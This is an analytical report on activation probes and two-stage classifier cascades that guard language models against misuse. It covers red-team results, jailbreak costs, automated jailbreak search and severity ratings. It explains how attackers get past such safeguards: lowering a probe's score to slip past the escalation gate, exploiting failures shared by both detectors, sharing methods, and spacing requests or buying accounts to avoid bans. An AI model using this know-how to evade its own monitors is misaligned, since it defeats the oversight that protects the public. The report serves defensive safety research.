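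In an invented exchange with three scored tokens, the text turns harmful only at the end, and the smoothed logits are −4, −3 and 2. With the label "harmful", the cross-entropy penalties are 4.02, 3.05 and 0.13. Their ordinary average is 2.40, and nearly all of it penalizes the probe for correctly scoring the first two tokens as harmless. Averaging with the softmax weights of 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991 instead reduces the penalty to 0.16, so training barely raises those low early scores. If the exchange were harmless but had the same logits, the high final score would be a false alarm, and the weighting would raise the penalty from 0.73 to 2.11.

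Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The probe also reads activations from every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers performed worse. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

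Training the probe took only about a quarter of the data that Anthropic had prepared for its external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used the scores of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 as labels, so the probe learned partly by imitating another safeguard. Plain labels from the original data gave similar results.

### Why the two stages work well together

Cunningham and colleagues compared the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with each detector set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier and let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious flaw if it refused them but is tolerable if it only escalates them.

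Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked best, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only a little. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the attacks by how suspicious they looked, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers, so the probe and the Haiku classifier make less similar errors. One likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's own processing of the text, while each external classifier has to interpret the text separately.

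This evidence comes from a fixed set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weight for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates the combinations' measured performance, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A cascade with the probe in front did better than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Since the second stage uses nearly all the compute, that implies escalating only about 1% of traffic. The production design escalates more than five times that share, which makes it safer than the hundredfold figure suggests.

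When the probe and the classifier make different errors, the cascade benefits mainly by refusing fewer harmless requests. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless exchanges, the classifier would flag 1%, and these errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.05%. The operator can then lower both thresholds and catch more attacks for the same number of mistaken refusals. Requiring both detectors to flag an exchange is a disadvantage when the exchange is harmful, because the attack gets through if either one misses it.

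### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as harmful, and sends only those in between to a language model. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but the language model doesn't check the probe's mistakes outside the middle range, and these can affect users.

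With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted test error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to a language model. Sending more made the results worse, because the language model then replaced some of the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's extra reasoning.

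The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade may not really be more accurate than Flash. Kramár and colleagues also drew the curve of computation against error by trying many thresholds on the test data, although they argue this does little harm. The saving in computation is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Like the other weighted errors from this study, the result provides little evidence about evasion.

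### When evading the probe evades both

The main objection to these designs is the critics' point that an attacker who fools the probe also avoids the stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues raised it themselves in 2025. The probe decides what reaches the classifier, so the whole system misses anything the probe misses.

Suppose the probe escalates half of the attacks designed to evade it, the classifier catches 90% of the attacks it reads, and the two succeed or fail independently. If the classifier reads only what the probe escalates, the cascade catches 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of these attacks. The classifier alone would catch 90% if it read everything. If both read everything and either could trigger a refusal, they would miss 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

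| Attacks the probe escalates | Probe as a gate | Classifier on everything | Either one can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 90% | 99.8% |

If the probe escalates 98% of attacks, the cascade catches almost as many as the classifier alone. The published results include probes close to both rows. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of a fixed collection of attacks, and the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of requests that a language model had disguised. Both figures use thresholds set for flagging, and a lower threshold for escalation would reduce both miss rates. But the attackers in the two tests were very different, and a probe that preserves almost all of the classifier's protection against one can remove half of it against the other.

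A better second stage helps only if the probe escalates enough attacks. If the operator uses the savings to run a second-stage classifier that catches 99% of the attacks it receives, the probe must escalate about 91% of attacks for the cascade to match the original classifier, which catches 90%. If the probe escalates only half, the cascade catches at most 50% of attacks, even with a perfect second stage.

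In the prompt-injection study, a white-box attack lowered the probe's catch rate from 100% to 47.5% and a separate text classifier's from 62.5% to 60%. By the same calculation, if their errors were independent, a gate that requires both to flag an input would have fallen from catching 62.5% to 28.5%, mostly because of the probe, while raising the alarm when either one flags an input would still have caught 79% after the attack.

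Anthropic's combined score adds another difficulty because the probe affects both the escalation and the final decision. Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a logit of 1 and the classifier gives it 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of harm. The combined score is 1.90, so a system that refuses above zero will refuse. If the attacker lowers the probe's logit to −3 and the exchange still crosses the escalation threshold, the combined score falls to −0.30 and the exchange passes, even though the classifier's logit is still 3. To fix this, the system could refuse whenever the classifier's score is very high, whatever the probe's score, but this would cause some extra false alarms.

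### When the errors are not independent

The calculation in the table assumes that whether an attack evades the probe is independent of whether it evades the classifier. In practice, some attacks are hard for both to detect. With catch rates of 50% and 90%, the share of attacks that both detect can be anywhere from 40% to 50%, so the gate performs badly in every case. Shared weaknesses do more harm when either one can refuse, because the combined catch rate can then fall from 100% to as low as 90%, which is no better than the classifier alone.

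Suppose that one attack in ten uses a disguise that works against both detectors. The probe catches 5% of these attacks and the classifier 9%. Of the other attacks, the probe catches 55% and the classifier 99%, so their overall rates are still 50% and 90%. If either detector can refuse a request, the system catches about 91% of attacks, instead of the 95% it would catch if the detectors' misses were independent. The probe therefore adds about one percentage point to what the classifier catches alone. An adaptive attacker would soon use only the disguise that works, and the system would then catch about 14% of attempts.

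Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where a single fault defeats several safeguards that seem separate. Anthropic's probe and external classifiers could fail together for several reasons. They were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, based on the same written rules about what counts as harmful, and the probe's training labels came from another classifier. If the rules leave out a kind of harmful request, every detector trained on them may miss it. The lower correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier is encouraging, but it reflects how they ranked a broad collection of old attacks, so it does not rule out a small group of attacks that defeats both.

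A cascade can also fail because of faults outside its detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could work as effective jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the system doesn't run it correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. They did not need to evade a detector, and adding more detectors to the same disabled pipeline would not have helped.

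### Ways to make the gate harder to pass

The simplest way to address the objection is to set the escalation threshold very low. An attacker then has to make a dangerous exchange score almost as low as an ordinary one, which is harder than keeping its score just below the refusal threshold. Anthropic did this in its earlier cascade, setting the first-stage threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming would reach the second stage.

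A lower threshold is also practical. The second stage uses nearly all of the production design's computation, so raising the escalation rate from 5.5% to 20% would increase the total from 3.5% to about 13% of what the earlier safeguards needed. This would catch many more adaptive attacks if most of them score just below the current threshold, but an attacker who can push the score as low as they like would still get through.

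Some known weaknesses of probes matter less when the probe only decides which requests to send to a second classifier. A probe that largely detects a request's topic, like those Schwarz tested, would be unusable for refusing requests because it would also block harmless ones on the same topic. As a first stage, it would send most discussion of a dangerous topic to the second classifier, which can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker would then have to hide the request's topic as well as its purpose.

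The probe in Anthropic's design also keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its reply. A request that scores low at first can still lead to escalation if the reply turns harmful, so the attacker has to keep the score low throughout. The published tests on Gemini covered only users' prompts, so they do not measure how much this helps.

The other reply is to add a check that does not depend on the probe's score. Suppose a small text classifier also runs on every exchange and independently escalates 60% of the attacks in the example, alongside the probe's 50%. Together they would miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and the second stage would catch 90% of the rest, so the system would catch 72% of attacks instead of 45%. But the extra check would take much more computation. In Anthropic's cascade without a probe, the small classifier alone used about 21% of the computation of the earlier safeguards.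 Adding it to the production design would raise the total from 3.5% to about 25%, or slightly more because of the additional escalations. Sending a random sample of traffic to the second stage as well would take less computation, but it would cover only the sampled exchanges.

McKenzie and colleagues similarly advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions, because targeted attacks can defeat probes. They recommend using a probe as one layer of a defence with several. When the probe acts as a gate, this only helps if at least one other layer also checks the traffic that the probe lets through.

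### Who runs probes now

The probes in Google's public Gemini models guard against cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues present the cascade with Flash as an experiment, so their results do not show that the live system uses this cascade.

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced new probes for cyber misuse when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which Fortune (2026) also reported. Cyber Security News reports that there are six new probes, but that figure is not in Anthropic's announcement. The probes measure activations while the model generates a response, and Anthropic's safeguards team uses them to find and investigate misuse. Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic might also block malicious traffic in real time, which they acknowledged would hinder some legitimate security research. Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts it banned for breaking its rules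 on cyber activity, and says it expanded its probes to cover high-risk behaviour it found there.

The objection about gates does not apply to a probe that only helps investigators find cases, as long as every other safeguard still reads the same traffic. By July 2026, however, Anthropic was apparently using a gate for cyber misuse too. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 as a two-stage system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 does not describe the safeguards' design, but it states that they match those of Claude Fable 5 in what they allow, except that they also let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic designed the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges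 as Fable 5, with a similar exception for source code. If NeuralTrust is right, all three models may use the same kind of cascade, but having similar rules about what to block does not prove that they use the same detectors.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage filters by topic. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast classifier that detects biology-related content and a second check that uses more compute to examine that content. Filtering by topic resembles using a misuse probe with a very low threshold. It sends many more harmless conversations to the second stage, but a user cannot avoid that stage merely by making a biology question sound innocent.

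## What an attack costs the attacker

A probe that attackers can evade may still prevent enough misuse to be worth using if evading it takes more time, skill or money than most attackers have. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic has argued that no provider can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them "very expensive to produce".

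An attacker needs time to find a method that works, and expertise that they either have or pay for. The operator may ban some of their accounts along the way. The method may damage the model's answers and make some of them useless. The operator may also patch the method, which limits how often the attacker can use it.

### Cost per use

An attacker pays for the search once, so its contribution to the cost of each use depends on how many uses follow:

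$$c = \frac{S}{N} + u$$

Here $c$ is the cost per use, $S$ is the full cost of the search (including expertise and lost accounts), $N$ is the number of uses before the patch, and $u$ is the effort each use takes.

In an invented example, a skilled person who values their time at $50 an hour spends 100 hours finding a way to evade the probe and loses ten accounts that cost $100 each to replace. The search costs $6,000 in total. Each question asked with the method then takes a couple of minutes, worth $2. If this person works alone and asks 20 questions before the developer patches the method, each question costs $302, including its share of the search. If a thousand people share the method and ask 20 questions each, the cost per question falls to $2.30.

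The operator is also more likely to learn of a method that circulates widely, so the patch may come sooner. In the table's last row, each of the thousand people gets only two questions answered.

| Who uses the method | Uses before the patch | Cost per use | Cost per use if the search costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | $302 | $602 |
| A thousand people, slow patch | 20,000 | $2.30 | $2.60 |
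| A thousand people, quick patch | 2,000 | $5.00 | $8.00 |

A safeguard that doubles the search cost doubles what the lone attacker pays per use, but it adds only 13% to the cost of a widely shared method with a slow patch. Patching ten times sooner raises the shared method's cost more, from $2.30 to $5. Probes may make faster patching possible because they are quick to train. Cunningham and colleagues could train several versions at once on the same activations, although they don't report how fast they could patch a live system.

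The average is misleading for a shared method because nobody pays it. The person who found the method paid $6,000, and everyone else pays $2 per use. A better safeguard makes the search harder, but it affects the other 999 people only if the person searching gives up, in which case nobody gets the method. The safeguard's effect on them therefore depends on whether anyone with the skill to find a method is willing to pay for the search and share the result.

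### The red-team results

Anthropic's red-teaming gives some idea of $S$. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed enough answers to at least six of the eight target questions. They divided the count by the number of queries, because the four systems received very different amounts of testing.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval |
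|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production design, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production design has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But the counts are too small to support that ranking. The intervals in the last column are not in the paper. They come from treating finds as rare, independent events, in which case the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution:

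$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected number of finds from that amount of testing, and $k$ is the actual number. The exact 95% interval runs from the $\lambda$ that gives a 2.5% chance of $k$ or more finds to the $\lambda$ that gives a 2.5% chance of $k$ or fewer. For a single find, the lower end solves $1 - e^{-\lambda} = 0.025$, which gives 0.025. The upper end solves $e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) = 0.025$, which gives 5.57, more than 200 times the lower end. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a red-teamer who finds one weakness may submit several attacks that exploit it, in which case the finds are not independent.

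All four intervals overlap, and any rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million falls within all of them. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the systems directly. The earlier safeguards and the production design had 14 finds between them. If both were equally hard to break, the production design would have had one find or none about 15% of the time, given its share of the queries. The comparison with the cascade without a probe matters more for judging the probe. The corresponding chance there is 51%, so the data are about what one would expect if adding the probe had made no difference to robustness.

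More testing of the same kind would not easily settle the question. If the true rates match the observed ones, 8.8 and 5.1 per million, Anthropic would need about 8 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At the pace of the production test, that would take roughly 70,000 hours of red-teaming per system.

The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the probe. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones with their scoring rubrics, which list what a good answer contains. It replaced API credits with free access, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. Some of these changes would make red-teamers more likely to find a jailbreak, while the lower reward for partial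 success could discourage them from submitting attacks that got only six questions answered. Both cascades were tested under the revised rules, but the one without a probe guarded Claude Opus 4 and the production design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The production design also used the probe's score in its final decision. So even a clear difference between the two results would not have shown how much harder the probe itself makes an attack.

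### Thirty hours or 1,736

The person who found the production design's one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from access logs that all the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is the better estimate of the effort needed to find such a vulnerability, because an attacker doesn't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds. The Poisson interval gives a range of about 310 to 69,000 hours per find. At $50 an hour, the central estimate is about $87,000 and the range is $16,000 to $3.4 million.

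No one found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight questions, so the results give only a lower bound of 580 hours for the average search, at 95% confidence.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production design's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, was the longest of any system. This is weak evidence, because the minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises, and the production design had only one. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 would take only about 2.3 hours on average. The cascade without a probe had an average discovery time of 33 hours, slightly longer than the production design's single find took. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such measures depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

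The hours can also make an attack look slower than it would be. If finds come at random at a rate of one per 1,736 hours of searching, a hundred people searching at the same time can expect the first find after about 17 hours each. That is fast enough to matter if the person who succeeds shares the method.

### Damage to the answers

An attack that gets past the safeguards can still make the model answer less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that had worked on the earlier safeguards, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

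The loss is larger than it looks because guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions. The model normally scored 49.2 points above guessing, but only 7.3 points above it under the first attack and 24 under the second. If these points roughly track how many answers are worth having, an attacker needs about seven times as many queries per useful answer with the first attack and about twice as many with the second.

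Errors also compound when a project has several steps. If each of five steps depends on an independent answer and the raw scores apply, the chance that all five answers are correct falls from 22% to 2.8% under the milder attack and to 0.4% under the harsher one. An attacker who can check the answers would lose much less, but one who relies on the model for knowledge they lack can't tell which steps are wrong.

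But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find methods that do less damage to the model's performance, because these two attacks differ so much. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite later research in which the loss of performance disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers cannot rely on it for safety. The figures also come from the earlier safeguards, and Cunningham and colleagues report none for the production design. It is therefore unclear whether having to keep a probe's score low pushes attackers towards more damaging methods.

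### Experts and automated search

The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the cascade without a probe either. Yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore reflects who took part as much as how robust the system was. Pay may be one reason the programme missed these jailbreaks, since the maximum bounty on the production design, had anyone won it, would have come to about $20 for each hour the group spent. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable attempt by outside experts on the design with the probe, so the only evidence that it resists universal jailbreaks comes from the kind of test that missed them in the design without one.

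Automation could lower the cost of a search by replacing human hours with computation. To test simple automation, Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit research group FAR.AI collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combines them. They then tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

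| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, expertise raised the share of universal combinations from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert mostly exploited weak points that random search had already found, but did so more efficiently. On the two stronger models, expertise raised the average success rate but still produced no universal jailbreak.

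These dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that they are not market prices. They are also averages, while an attacker can stop at the first success. If successes come at random, half of attackers would find a universal jailbreak of Grok for less than about $40.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound that depends on the size of the test. Zero successes in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or one in 333. Timm and colleagues also left out the methods that benefit most from automation, which repeatedly adjust an attack based on the target's replies. An attacker who uses them might pay less, or might succeed where random combinations never would. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that obtained help with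 cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI's combinations did not break.

The test provides little evidence about probes in particular, because Timm and colleagues tested each company's safeguards as a whole from the outside. They could not tell which component stopped an attack or whether a given probe was active. Google uses probes against cyber misuse in its public Gemini models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly. Claude Fable 5, which may have a probe in front of a stronger classifier, did well.

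Finding jailbreaks has become more expensive for some models despite better tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Davies gives consistent figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. He attributes the progress to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. Assuming an expert costs $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. That would deter someone who is just curious, but not a group that can afford a laboratory. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

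Automation has made the search very cheap where safeguards are weak. For the best-defended models, safeguards seem to have improved faster than automation so far, though automated tools still helped the experts who broke Anthropic's cascade. None of these studies isolates the effect of automation, which would require testing the same safeguards with older and newer tools. Defenders can also use these tools. Timm and colleagues point out that software like theirs could generate millions of attacks as training data, so the weaknesses it finds easily should also be easy to patch.

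### Tests in which nobody is banned

On a live service, an attacker can lose accounts while searching for an attack that works. Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, including the 832 whose cyber activity it analysed. Red-teamers in the bounty programme had free access and were invited to attack. Cunningham and colleagues do not mention banning any of them, and bans would have defeated the programme's purpose.

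The red-teaming data allow a rough estimate of how much bans could add to an attacker's costs. The 198,000 queries counted for the production design came only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a cutoff meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. Those queries must therefore have included at least 9,900 refusals. If an operator closed an account after 20 refusals, the red-teamers would have gone through about 495 accounts. At the invented price of $100 per account, bans would have added nearly $50,000 to the $87,000 for their time.

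A real attacker could make an attack easier by practising on an open model, spacing out risky requests or buying stolen accounts for less than $100. An operator could make it harder by linking accounts that share a payment card or device. A probe can help even if the attacker eventually evades it, because most searches for a working attack involve many failures first. Its scores can flag failed attempts that are too ambiguous to refuse, which helps the operator decide whom to ban. We can't tell from the red-team results how much this helps.

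Bounty tests also understate the effort an attack takes. Red-teamers received sample questions and their grading rubrics, so they could tell when an answer was good enough. Someone trying to learn how to make a weapon has no rubric to check answers against.

### How long a method lasts

Operators can patch an attack method quickly once they learn of it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak soon led the US government to impose controls that took the model offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

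How much the remaining 1% helps an attacker depends on why those attempts get through. If they succeed by chance, an attacker needs about 100 tries for each success. That raises the cost per use in the example from $2 to $200, and the 99 blocked attempts could lead to a ban. If success depends on the wording, an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it for $2 each time.

Patches also tend to be narrower than the weakness behind them. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they adapted most of their techniques instead of copying published prompts. The adapted techniques often still worked. An attacker may therefore not have to pay for a full search again after a patch. If finding a new variation costs a tenth as much as the original search, the lone attacker in the example can get another 20 answers for $600 plus $2 each, or $32 per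 answer instead of $302.

An attack method lasts longer when it is kept secret, because an operator cannot patch a method that it has neither detected nor heard about. A lone attacker who asks 20 careful questions gives the operator few chances to notice. AI Frontiers argues that companies should give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks. Methods that honest people find would then stop working sooner. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

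### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which combines some of these costs with the harm an attack makes possible. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had begun developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

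Four scores determine the level. Two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.

The other two measure the attacker's costs:

- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It corresponds roughly to a low $u$ in the cost formula.
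- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the method in the first place, which corresponds to a low $S$.

The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if no patch is likely soon. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, however little effort it takes. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

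The scale handles shared methods better than an average cost does. A method that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets the full score once it is public. This fits the example above, where finding the method cost one person $6,000 and copying it cost the others nothing. The scale also accounts for damaged answers, because it gives a lower capability gain to output that an expert has to sort into good and bad. It does not score the accounts an attacker would lose.

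The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar system for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, including ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores zero for discovery if finding it takes a great deal of paid computation, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

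## How many attackers are skilled, and how much harm they do

The difficulty of an attack limits how many people can evade a probe, but the probe's value also depends on how much harm those people would do. If one attacker in a hundred is skilled, a probe that stops only the other 99 could prevent nearly all of the harm or very little of it, depending on how much of the harm the skilled attacker would cause.

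The share of harm that a probe averts is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i d_i}{\sum_i n_i h_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of attackers of type $i$, $h_i$ is the harm each would do if nothing stopped them, and $d_i$ is the share of type $i$ attackers that the probe detects. The formula assumes that detecting an attacker prevents all of their harm.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, of whom 990 are casual users and 10 are determined. The probe detects 90% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones, so it catches 891 casual users and 1 determined user. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If a casual user does 1 unit of harm and a determined user does 10, the probe prevents (891 + 10)/(990 + 100), or 83%, of the harm. If a determined user does 1,000 units, it prevents (891 + 1,000)/(990 + 10,000), or 17%.

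| Harm per determined user, relative to a casual user | Share of harm from determined users | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 89% |
| 10 | 9% | 83% |
| 99 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 17% |

The averted share falls below half once a determined user does more than 99 times as much harm as a casual one. At that ratio the two groups cause equal harm, so the averted share is halfway between their detection rates. The threshold depends heavily on the number of determined users, and would be 19 times if there were 50 of them among the 1,000.

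### Attempts and people

The detection rate in the formula is per person, but most tests of probes report a rate per request. The selected Gemini probe caught 91.4% of plain cyber requests and 57.5% of those that a language model had rewritten. If we use these per-request rates for casual and determined users, and keep the thousandfold harm ratio, the probe averts 61% of the harm.

But a determined user can try again. If attempts are independent, the probe catches all five of a user's rewritten requests only 6% of the time (0.575⁵). If one success is enough to do the harm and casual users try only once, the share of harm averted drops from 61% to 14%.

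Real tests also show a gap between the share of attempts stopped and the share of attackers stopped. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, in a passage on prompt injection, that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the safeguards would stop about 93% of attempts but only about half of the attackers.

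A ban can interrupt this sequence, but only until the attacker opens another account. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, a developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort evasion takes, then uses that estimate in a quantitative risk model instead of assuming a fixed detection rate. This approach is better than the formula above, but it still needs assumptions about who the attackers are.

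### Who gets caught

AI companies publish the most detailed evidence on how people misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly using Claude's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

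Several cases show how much harm a few people can do. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records.

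Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes adversaries moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. For the first time, Google found a case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

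Other operations achieved very little, even with state backing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose posts got little or no engagement. Anthropic found the same lack of engagement for most of the influence operations it disrupted, and the largest real audiences came from state broadcasters that already had listeners. In influence operations, a professional may therefore do hardly more harm than an amateur.

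None of this shows how many attackers there are, because Anthropic counts accounts, and the number of accounts can differ widely from the number of people. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Another account, which drafted a grant application for virus research, was a relay with more than a dozen customers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude.

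The overall ban totals are even harder to interpret because they cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic overturned 42,000, so some of the banned users had done nothing wrong.

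### Skill and risk among banned accounts

Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned cyber accounts comes closest to a breakdown of attackers by skill. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so differences in skill account for about 8% of its variation (r² ≈ 0.08).

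The tasks people gave the model were more informative. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

If skill and harm are this weakly related, the critics' view that a few experts do most of the damage needs adjusting. But we can't calculate the harm ratio in the formula from these scores. Each score is a sum of components, capped at 100, so a user with twice the average score may have done a thousand times the average harm. The group behind an espionage campaign that compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries scored 100, only about twice the average. The correlation also covers only people Anthropic caught, and it concerns skill at hacking, not skill at getting past a probe.

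The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise if Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching riskier users, relative to low-risk ones. But the researchers also see more users asking for help inside networks those users have already entered, which suggests that part of the increase is real.

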